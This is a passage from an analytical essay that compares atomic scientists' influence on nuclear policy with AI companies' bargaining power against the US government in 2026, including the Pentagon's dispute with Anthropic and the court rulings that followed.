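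| Episode | Formal position | Did the state already want it? | Powerful ally in government | Experts | Public pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | None | No | None | Divided | None, because of secrecy | Lost |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | None for most of the lobbyists | Unclear | McMahon, Snyder, later Truman | Divided at first | Strong | Won civilian control, lost on secrecy |
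| Acheson–Lilienthal Report, 1946 | Temporary board | Yes on seeking an agreement, doubtful on giving up the bomb | Acheson | Mostly united, except on denaturing | Wide interest, little of it in the details | Shaped the American proposal, but no treaty |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Statutory committee | No | Lilienthal, who was leaving | Divided | Little, mostly for the bomb | Lost |
| Livermore, 1952 | Lawrence ran a government-funded laboratory | The Air Force did, the AEC did not | Air Force, Joint Committee | Divided | None | Won |
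| Test ban, 1957–63 | White House committee | Presidents increasingly did, the AEC and Pentagon did not | Eisenhower, Kennedy | Divided | Strong, over fallout | Suspension in 1958, partial ban in 1963 |
| ABM Treaty, 1967–72 | White House committee, later mostly none | No in 1967, unclear by 1972 | McNamara, later some senators | Divided | Strong near the proposed sites | Lost in 1967, treaty in 1972 |

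Two of the entries on what the state wanted are doubtful. In October 1945 the state seemed to want the May–Johnson bill, but Truman dropped it within two months and was supporting a civilian commission by February 1946. If he had preferred civilian control all along, the scientists only helped him get what he wanted. It seems more likely that he had no firm view, since he changed his position so quickly after Snyder explained the bill's faults.

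The ABM Treaty is a harder case. Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, argues that the tied Senate vote of 1969 convinced Nixon's administration that the Safeguard missile defence system had no future, so it decided to bargain the system away. If so, opponents of missile defence helped change what the American government wanted. The Soviet physicist Millionshchikov drafted a report shortly before his death in 1972 that credited the treaty partly to informal talks between scientists. He had defended missile defence in 1964, which makes him a better witness than someone who had always opposed it. But he was writing to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 15 years of Pugwash meetings, so he had a reason to make them sound worthwhile.

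### Being the decision-maker

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's case study of how Szilard, Bohr and other scientists failed to control the bomb. Burja and Lerangis conclude that to influence decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker." In their view, expertise, prestige, good arguments and access are not enough, because the people in charge can still ignore you.

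Szilard's meeting with Byrnes fits this thesis well. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), Szilard proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly on nuclear weapons. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression on him.

Szilard was much more successful when the decision belonged to scientists. According to Ord, he persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. In May 1940 he also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on making what we now call plutonium. Neither decision needed an official's agreement. Ord thinks the silence about graphite probably forced German researchers to rely on a vulnerable supply of heavy water, although they also seem to have missed accurate Soviet measurements in a prominent journal.

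The 1946 Act is the best counterexample to Burja and Lerangis's thesis. The young scientists who fought the May–Johnson bill held no office and had no vote in Congress, but without them Congress would probably have passed something close to that bill. Holding office also guaranteed less than the thesis suggests. In 1949 a majority of the AEC's commissioners, including its chairman, Lilienthal, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, and Truman still approved it. Burja and Lerangis could answer that Truman was the real decision-maker. But then almost nobody except the president counts as a decision-maker on the largest questions, which makes the thesis nearly true by definition.

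Burja and Lerangis's thesis is also about *reliable* influence, which few advisers have ever had. The seat-at-the-table argument does not require influence to be reliable, so their thesis could be correct without refuting it.

Langosco accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with, but is not fully convinced by the stronger version of the thesis. Ramiro, a commenter on the review, objects that Szilard and Bohr failed because they were attempting something very hard, not because they were naive or powerless. Ramiro also points out that officials regarded them as experts on developing the bomb, which gave officials no reason to defer to them about using it. This explains Byrnes's reaction better than bad manners do. Ramiro's suggestion that Szilard might have succeeded if Roosevelt had lived a few days longer is less convincing, because Roosevelt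 had already heard a similar case from Bohr and within weeks had agreed to have Bohr watched.

### Advice that matches what the state wants

Ramiro thinks scientists have succeeded elsewhere because their conclusions were closer to what officials wanted. One example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

Much of the nuclear history supports this. The two clear defeats in the table, over the Franck Report and the hydrogen bomb, are also the two cases in which the deciding officials had a fairly clear preference against the advice. Teller's career offers an even better comparison because the adviser is the same in both cases. He got his laboratory in 1952, when the Air Force wanted more work on the hydrogen bomb, but failed to stop the test ban in 1963, when the president wanted a treaty.

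Missile defence is the main difficulty for the explanation that the scientists' influence held when their advice matched the state's priorities. Johnson and Nixon both still wanted to deploy a system after hearing the scientists' objections. The opponents kept campaigning, and Nixon first moved the interceptors away from the cities and then agreed to a treaty with the Soviet Union that allowed each country two sites. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The explanation can't be tested if we infer the state's priorities from which branch of government won, for example by replying that Congress is part of the state and had turned against the system. To test it, we have to name the official whose wishes mattered and find out what he wanted before he heard the advice.

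Even where the explanation is right, it may describe how officials selected advice rather than how scientists influenced policy. If advice succeeded only when it matched what officials wanted, the scientists would have had a great deal of access but almost no influence.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, suggests how the scientists could still have had some influence. He describes the "political selection" of ideas, in which experts develop new ways of thinking about a problem and political leaders adopt some of them. The arms control experts he studied were several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, so leaders had a range of ideas to choose from. On this view, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal influenced American policy in 1946 by adding international ownership to a list of options that had previously contained only inspection, though they could not make leaders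 keep choosing it.

### Political skill and allies

Zaidi and Dafoe advise scientists to become politically sophisticated and find allies. The strongest argument for this advice comes from comparing Szilard with Vannevar Bush, who was trying to influence the same government at about the same time.

Bush moved to Washington before the war to run a research institute and learned how the city worked. According to Palladium, in 1940 he planned a new organisation for military research and won support in the armed services, Congress and the administration. His most important ally was Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, who briefed the president before bringing Bush to see him. Roosevelt approved the plan in less than ten minutes. Bush later admitted that critics were right to call this an "end run" around established channels. Once in charge, he insisted that everyone else go through channels,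 and told Lawrence that he could either follow the procedure or be "utterly on the outside". Szilard could collect signatures, but he had no comparable organisation or patron.

Bush and Szilard are not fully comparable because they wanted different things. Bush asked a president who was worried about war for more weapons research, and he generally left decisions about using the weapons to generals and politicians. Szilard wanted scientists to help make those decisions. The times when Bush, like Szilard, asked for something unwelcome are a fairer test of his skill. From 1944 he and Conant pressed for an approach to the Soviet Union, but Truman did almost nothing about it at Potsdam. In November 1945 Bush proposed a new committee of diplomats, scientists and members of Congress to make atomic policy, but was rebuffed, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. He complained to Stimson that he had never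 taken part in anything "so completely unorganized".

Allies in government seem to matter more than personal skill. Every success in the table, including the partial ones, involved a powerful official. This is not very strong evidence, since laws and treaties always need a powerful supporter and historians looking back will always find one. Cases where allies failed are more useful evidence. McNamara brought the science advisers to Johnson in 1967 but still ended up announcing a missile defence that year. Skill and allies probably help most when officials are undecided or disagree with one another, as they did over the 1946 Act and Livermore.

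### Whether officials have other experts

According to Gianos (1974), in *Scientists as Policy Advisers*, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky thought that the scientific elite's power was partly an illusion and partly a product of its time. Officials who doubted their own competence, and knew that the public trusted scientists, had asked scientists for help. Sapolsky expected officials to turn to other groups as priorities shifted. The naval officer Michael Axel, cited by Matias, makes the related argument that officials feel pressed to rely on experts' speculation because countries rarely use nuclear weapons, which leaves officials little experience to go on.

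Oppenheimer's experience supports Sapolsky's explanation. He drafted much of the 1946 plan when Acheson and Lilienthal depended on him for the physics. By late 1949, members of Congress could also hear from Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez, and his committee lost the debate over the hydrogen bomb.

Officials had the fewest alternatives to the Manhattan Project's physicists during the war, yet that was when officials did the most to keep them out of policy. Being irreplaceable helped the scientists stay civilians in 1943, because they could refuse to come to Los Alamos, but it did not help them decide what happened to the bomb once they had agreed to build it.

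Experts also disagreed in nearly every episode in the table, whether the scientists in question won or lost, so disagreement alone cannot explain the results. Rival experts mainly weaken whoever already has an official's attention. This hurt Oppenheimer in 1949 but helped Bethe and Rabi after 1957, when Eisenhower stopped depending on the physicists Strauss chose for him.

### The role of the public

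Von Hippel argues instead that scientists have been able to change nuclear policy when the public was interested. He thinks the atomic scientists' influence faded after 1946 because public interest subsided and the scientists went back to research and teaching. The 1946 Act, the test ban and the fight over missile defence all fit this explanation. The creation of the Livermore laboratory does not, but its founders were asking for more weapons work, which powerful officials already wanted.

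It therefore seems most plausible that scientists can succeed in private when they recommend what powerful officials want, but usually need outside pressure or a divided government when they recommend restraint. The public may sometimes have deserved most of the credit. Residents near the planned missile sites, for instance, needed little help from physicists to object. But nobody could see fallout, and scientific work gave people a reason to worry about it. A community project in St Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth and found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the nuclear tests.

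### Did they need to have built the bomb?

Having worked on the bomb gave the scientists a clear advantage in the autumn of 1945. Members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet the young atomic scientists, and hardly anyone else could explain the weapon. But the scientists could use this advantage only once the bomb was no longer secret. By then many of them were returning to universities, and they did not have to go on building weapons to keep the advantage.

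Leaving the project early did not give a scientist influence. Rotblat's departure changed nothing at the time because he had to hide his reasons. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that scientists gave up their power too easily, since the government could not have built the bomb without them and they could have threatened to leave. He points out that leading opponents of the hydrogen bomb kept taking part in the programme after Truman overruled them. He draws on Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who thinks the only person to quit over the hydrogen bomb was his own father, a factory designer who also kept his reasons secret.

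Belfield is right that the scientists had bargaining power, but it depended on timing and numbers. If a group of senior physicists had left Los Alamos together in 1944, they might have delayed the bomb by many months. By 1950 the government had more people to choose from, and some of them were eager to do the work. A threat to leave would also have required the scientists to agree, which they seldom did.

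Several people gained influence over nuclear policy without having built a bomb. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, turned down an offer to work at Los Alamos. In 1957 he organised a petition against atmospheric testing that 11,000 scientists signed. A Senate subcommittee summoned him in 1960 and questioned him about communist help with the petition. His effect on the 1963 test ban treaty is hard to separate from that of the general fear of fallout, but so is the effect of the government's own advisers.

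Many of the people who developed arms control theory around 1960, such as the economist Thomas Schelling, were not physicists. Belfield notes that many members of the Harvard and MIT seminar where they discussed it later joined the government, and that some contributed to the 1972 agreements. Thomas Cochran was working for an environmental group when he helped put American seismologists near the Soviet test site in 1986. Von Hippel thinks this project encouraged Congress to press for a test ban, and in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests. The end of the Cold War must also have made that vote much easier.

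By contrast, Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, failed to sway Khrushchev. In 1961, Sakharov told him in person that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, and the tests went ahead.

Livermore's influence depended on building weapons, because new weapons were what the laboratory had to offer. Building weapons may also have helped Bethe. The AEC could not easily dismiss a man who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, and Eisenhower needed advisers whose standing matched Teller's. But the right test of the seat-at-the-table argument is to compare Bethe with an equally able physicist who had never worked on a weapon. Bethe's advantage was large in 1945, when the other physicist would have known almost nothing about the bomb. By the 1960s it was probably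 small, because outsiders could learn most of the relevant physics and the government could give them security clearances to learn the rest.

### Limits of the comparison

Seven episodes are far too few to separate the effects of five possible causes, and the episodes are not independent. Oppenheimer had a part in the first five, and the result of one often shaped the next. His advice on the hydrogen bomb became a charge against him in 1953, and Rabi's anger that Teller and Lawrence had access to Eisenhower was part of the background to the new White House committee. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the whole early history of international control amounts to roughly one observation, because a single large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend paying more attention to how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to information than to the final result.

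The evidence is also mostly American. Historians have much better records of what Truman's advisers told him than of what Soviet physicists told Stalin, and the account of Khrushchev's reply to Sakharov comes from Sakharov's memoirs. Scientists may have had more or less influence in Moscow than the available records show.

Hindsight affects both the choice of cases and the judgements about them. Ord admits that his list of the most important individuals is somewhat biased towards people who turned out to have large effects. Belfield concedes that critics could accuse him of choosing his main examples by their outcome. The episodes in the table are well known because people fought over them, so the table probably leaves out advice that quietly stopped a bad proposal. It is also hard to judge what a government wanted without being swayed by what it eventually did. Someone filling in the table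 in October 1945 would probably have written that Truman wanted the War Department's bill, and would probably have expected the young scientists to lose.

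## How private AI developers differ from the bomb's builders

No scientist owned the bomb, but AI companies own their models and sell access to them. If owners have more bargaining power than employees, the scientists' record may understate what AI developers can achieve.

### What researchers make of the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. It sorts them into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz argues that the comparison has uses that don't depend on close similarity, in reply to critics' usual objection that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. She says researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence and learn from approaches that failed. She adds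 that the comparison makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered an international monopoly on dangerous atomic work.

Hatz's reply is convincing for those uses, but it supports the seat-at-the-table argument less, because none of her four areas is mainly about the builders' own political influence. Anyone who uses the physicists' record to estimate how often builders change policy assumes that AI developers are in a similar bargaining position.

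Zaidi and Dafoe list seven differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI and will probably keep advancing it whatever governments do, while states controlled and paid for early nuclear technology. AI is less secret, it is already valuable across the economy, and newcomers can enter the field more easily. Its accident risks are harder to see and probably harder to manage, and a treaty limiting it would be harder to verify. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, but the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau.

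They add four differences in the historical setting. The bomb came at the end of a catastrophic war, and everyone could see what it had done to two cities. The great powers of 1945 were recent allies with incompatible economic systems, and they knew less about each other than today's powers do.

Two of these differences greatly affect how much influence AI developers have. As long as AI keeps improving, a government will want the next model and need the people who can make it. But AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which weakens developers who want to warn officials. They often have to start by persuading officials that AI is dangerous, whereas the scientists did not have to persuade Congress in 1945 that the bomb was.

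### What Oppenheimer and an AI company could withhold

Oppenheimer had left Los Alamos by January 1946, when Acheson's committee needed a plan for international control, so he was free to refuse to help. The table compares what he could have withheld from the government with what an AI company can withhold from it in 2026.

| | Oppenheimer, 1946 | AI company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product | Nothing. The Army held the bombs | Access to its models, unless a contract or a lawful order requires it |
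| The means of making more | Nothing. The government owned the plants and the uranium | The models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), its training methods and its computing |
| Labour | His own | Its whole staff's, as long as they stay |
| Improvements | His own future ideas | Every later model and update |
| The government's alternative | Other physicists, including those Groves wanted to appoint | Rival companies |

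A refusal burdens the government with roughly the trouble of switching to the best substitute, plus any loss in quality. Both would have been modest if Oppenheimer had refused. The plan might have been worse without him, and perhaps would have relied on inspection, but the government would still have had its bombs and a committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves.

The company can cause much greater disruption. When the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic in early 2026, it allowed a six-month transition in which the company would keep serving the military, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon evidently could not replace the company's models immediately. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) also warned that coercing Anthropic could set back the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

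Competition limits this advantage. By February 2026 Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). The Pentagon is also trying to make switching suppliers easier. A January order requires military AI systems to allow "component replacement at commercial velocity", as quoted in Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026). Livermore similarly gave officials an alternative to Los Alamos, but the government took years to build that second weapons laboratory, whereas several AI companies already exist.

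So one company can withhold far more than Oppenheimer could, but perhaps only for months. The leading companies could do more by refusing together, but they compete for the same contracts, and an agreement between them might break antitrust law.

AI companies own their models but rent much of their computing, so a government that could not seize a model might still put pressure on whoever supplies the chips or data centres. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see computing as the one part of AI that governments can control in roughly the way they control nuclear material. On the whole, though, ownership strengthens the developer's position. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies made 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments made two, so governments had very few models of their own to use instead.

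Even the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science that President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project, depends on private companies. Its partners include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. CAFE, a legal commentary site, contrasts the programme with the bomb, which the government owned. When the government announced the Genesis Mission, it had not settled who would own the results.

### Revenue, rights, users and secrecy

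In May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion, 47 times its level in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Its revenue for the third quarter alone was $17 billion, according to a securities filing in November. Bloomberg Government valued the company at $380 billion in February. After its first day of public trading, on 19 November, it was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

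With this much money, a company can survive losing a government contract and pay for years of litigation and lobbying. The young scientists who fought the May–Johnson bill had a small office and one secretary. But such a company also depends on its revenue. The same filing reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which Anthropic blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that spends so heavily has to keep investors and lenders confident, which makes it hard to sustain a long fight with a government that can interrupt its sales. Oppenheimer had a university post and no shareholders to reassure. On balance, money probably increases a company's influence, but mostly by helping it resist demands rather than persuade.

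Legal rights help AI companies in a similar way. A company can challenge an unlawful order in court, and Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that courts can sometimes suspend such an order within days. Oppenheimer, by contrast, had to defend himself before a board that Strauss had picked. The atomic scientists could also speak and lobby, and did so effectively in 1946, but they could not support their arguments with classified facts, whereas an AI company can publish most of what it knows.

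The government was the bomb's only customer, whereas more than a billion people use AI for many purposes, which makes AI companies less dependent on government contracts. A government that shut down a popular model would also anger businesses and voters, which ought to protect the company. But its users are not necessarily political allies, and many of them could switch to a rival the same day. Selling worldwide also exposes the company to government restrictions on foreign users. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic shut off two models for everyone after a June 2026 order to cut off foreigners, because it could not check its users' nationality at scale.

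Openness also has mixed effects. It lets AI companies take their case to the public, which the wartime scientists could not do, but it weakens the companies' claim to special knowledge. Officials in 1946 needed a physicist with a security clearance to explain the bomb, whereas outsiders can test a released AI model and tell officials what they find. Singh argues that nobody outside the companies can measure who is winning the AI race, so the figures come from people who profit from them. She overstates this for released models, but the companies still know much more than anyone else about unreleased ones, and officials might need the companies most for those models.

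### Executives hold the power

Gibbons thinks that writers on the nuclear analogy have neglected command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She begins with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, cannot kill millions of people in half an hour, but they too make enormously consequential decisions as individuals when they release a model. The harm comes later, when other people use the model maliciously. Gibbons wants the US government to have time to deal with such threats.

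Comparing an AI company's chief executive to a president has limits, because a president's authority comes from an election and the law, while investors, directors and competitors can all constrain a chief executive. But the comparison shows a change in who counts as a builder. The head of an AI company has something like Groves's and Oppenheimer's jobs combined, and so can offer or refuse the government things that no physicist could.

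AI researchers are in a weaker position than Oppenheimer's committee was. Its members did not work for the AEC's chairman and could tell him directly that the hydrogen bomb was a mistake. An AI researcher's advice usually has to go through an employer first. Someone who joins a company to influence policy gets, at best, a share of the company's influence, and may have to persuade its executives before anyone in government hears the advice. Even Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could not get Google to agree to an independent oversight board after three years of trying.

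### Whether officials should believe a company

Commercial interest may also make a company's advice less credible than a salaried physicist's. Investors expect a return, so a company that would profit from a weak rule has a reason to recommend one. An official who knows this should give the recommendation less weight.

A hypothetical example shows how much less a company's safety claim should count than an independent adviser's. Suppose an official thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The company would call the model safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 80% of the time if it was not. An adviser with no financial stake would call it safe 90% of the time if it was safe and 30% of the time if it was not. After the company calls the model safe, the official should put the chance that it is safe at only about 54%. The same statement from the adviser should raise it to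 75%.

The physicists also had personal interests at stake. Teller wanted a laboratory, and contractors paid Bethe. But they had much less at stake than AI developers do, because no physicist stood to gain billions of dollars from a regulation.

A company's advice can be more credible when following it would cost the company money. Rozenshtein quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for officials to be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Anthropic could lose a great deal under such a rule, but its competitors might lose more, and warning about a product's dangers can be a way to advertise its power. Officials cannot easily tell whether such advice is motivated by concern about safety or by commercial advantage. They should probably trust companies most on technical facts that someone else can check, and least on what the rules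 should be.

### Cutting off contracts and exports

In 1946 Congress passed a law giving the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material. No comparable law covers AI, but the government has several narrower powers, some of which it used or threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026.

The government's simplest way to put pressure on an AI company is to stop buying from it. The Pentagon can also label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, which can keep the company out of other contractors' military work. Nobody has a right to a government contract, but the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for what they say. Exclusion punishes a company without giving the government any control over its models. It also ends the government's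 role as a customer, one of the main reasons officials listen to the company.

Export controls apply to the company's commercial business. The Commerce Department can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how the department applied this to AI in June 2026. Under the department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A company that lets foreigners use its model might therefore need a licence even if the model never leaves an American data centre.

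The legal difficulty is that users send a question and get an answer without receiving the model's weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on millions of answers. But the rules exempt object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) from the ban on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the department's position novel and uncertain.

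The First Amendment limits export controls too. In 1996 a federal court agreed with Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the encryption program Snuffle, that requiring a licence to publish his work restricted his speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, report that the appeals court would not extend this to object code, and that the case is not binding precedent. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are an AI company's most valuable property.

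The government can act long before a court settles any of this. The department's head of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the department relaxed the order for a list of approved organisations within about two weeks.

### Compelling a company to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed for the Korean War, gives the president more direct power. He can require a company to fill government orders before its other orders, which is routine in defence procurement. He can also require a company to accept a contract, and he can allocate materials and services on conditions he sets. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about it.

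Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands that the government might make of an AI company. The first is for the existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. Officials could call this the same product on different terms, while the company could answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government. The second demand is that the company retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This looks much more like ordering a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow, and courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from vague statutes. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment by making a company express values it rejects, but no court has decided whether training a model counts as expression.

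The Constitution also limits a president's power to take over a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who took over an AI company without citing a statute would face the same objection, but one who relied on the Defense Production Act could argue that Congress had already given him the authority.

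The government may not need to win in court. The Defense Production Act carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably obey under protest and sue, and the threat alone might make it compromise. The Act's last extension was due to expire in September 2026, but the administration was still invoking it in October, for oil refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for turning it into a general tool for economic intervention.

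### Buying a share of the company

The government could also take ownership stakes in AI developers. It had generally avoided owning stakes in private companies for decades, as Harrell (2025) points out in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, until it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that it held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026.

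Proposals for government ownership of AI companies vary widely. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had floated giving the government a 5% stake, while a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies. A small stake with no special rights would give the government little control, but half the votes would let it choose the directors of most companies.

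A company can agree to sell or give away shares, but if the government takes them, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay fair compensation. Half of Anthropic would have cost about $875 billion at its value after the first day of trading. Sanders proposes a tax payable in shares, which would avoid paying compensation but invite a lawsuit over whether it was really a tax. American Action Forum adds that even a voluntary transfer would need Congress to create a fund and name an agency to hold the shares. But *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) found that the Pentagon had taken stakes in suppliers without stating a legal basis. Later that month, *'This pushes the boundaries'* (Mueller, 2026) reported on a legal opinion that defended the stakes.

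Government part-ownership might even increase a company's influence. A government that profits from a company's growth has a reason to regulate it lightly, and officials who sit on its board would hear its arguments regularly.

### Classifying AI research

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain facts about atomic weapons secret no matter who discovered them. Congress could do the same for dangerous AI research, and Mark and Scher treat the Act as a ready precedent. They think the executive branch would need a new statute before it could impose such secrecy.

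A ban on publishing research is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech before it happens, and courts presume such bans unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which would be hard to show for a general method of training better models. Courts have hardly tested the atomic precedent. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question.

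If the courts upheld classification, it would change AI developers' position more than any of the government's other powers would. Companies would still own their computers and shares, but their staff would need security clearances to do their most advanced work. The government could then revoke a troublesome executive's or researcher's clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer, and cut him off from the knowledge that made his advice worth having, without taking over the company.

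## AI developers and the US government in 2026

In 2026 the US government used some of these powers against AI companies and threatened to use others. These disputes are the first direct evidence of how much influence a private developer keeps when the state asserts control. Historians can read what Truman's advisers told him in 1949, but the evidence for 2026 is limited to court filings, public statements and reporters' unnamed sources, so any judgement about what officials would otherwise have done is more tentative.

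### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already supplying the military when its dispute with the Pentagon began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

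In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that surveillance law predated what AI now made possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His point about reliability was technical advice about how a model behaves, the kind of knowledge that is supposed to make officials listen to the people who build a technology.

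Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

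The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. On 2 March Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote a memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". But the negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording, saying "I think we are very close here."

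### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The table compares the California court's order with the ruling of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's ruling at length.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
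|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| What makes a supplier a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the Pentagon needs, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions |
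| Right to be heard | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | The need for speed justified hearing Anthropic afterwards |
| Effect | Blocks the wider ban on agencies and contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The D.C. Circuit's majority replied that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Control over future models gives a developer much of its bargaining power, but the majority treated that control as a legal reason to exclude Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or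 risk the same label.

The California court explains the orders of 27 February better, because fear of sabotage gave the government no reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their civilian business. But the D.C. Circuit's explanation of the narrower exclusion is plausible. In January Hegseth had ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts, so Anthropic would probably have lost its military work over the two limits even if it had never criticised anyone.

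The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, including a data platform that the military used to sort and analyse intelligence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the later stages of the move. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

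Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" with the appeals ruling (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

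Anthropic wanted the military to accept two limits, but the military replaced Anthropic instead, so the company failed to influence policy. Even a complete victory in court would not change that, because the California judge also held that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Hegseth had other suppliers willing to help him, roughly as Truman in 1950 had Teller and Lawrence, who supported building the hydrogen bomb when other scientists opposed it.

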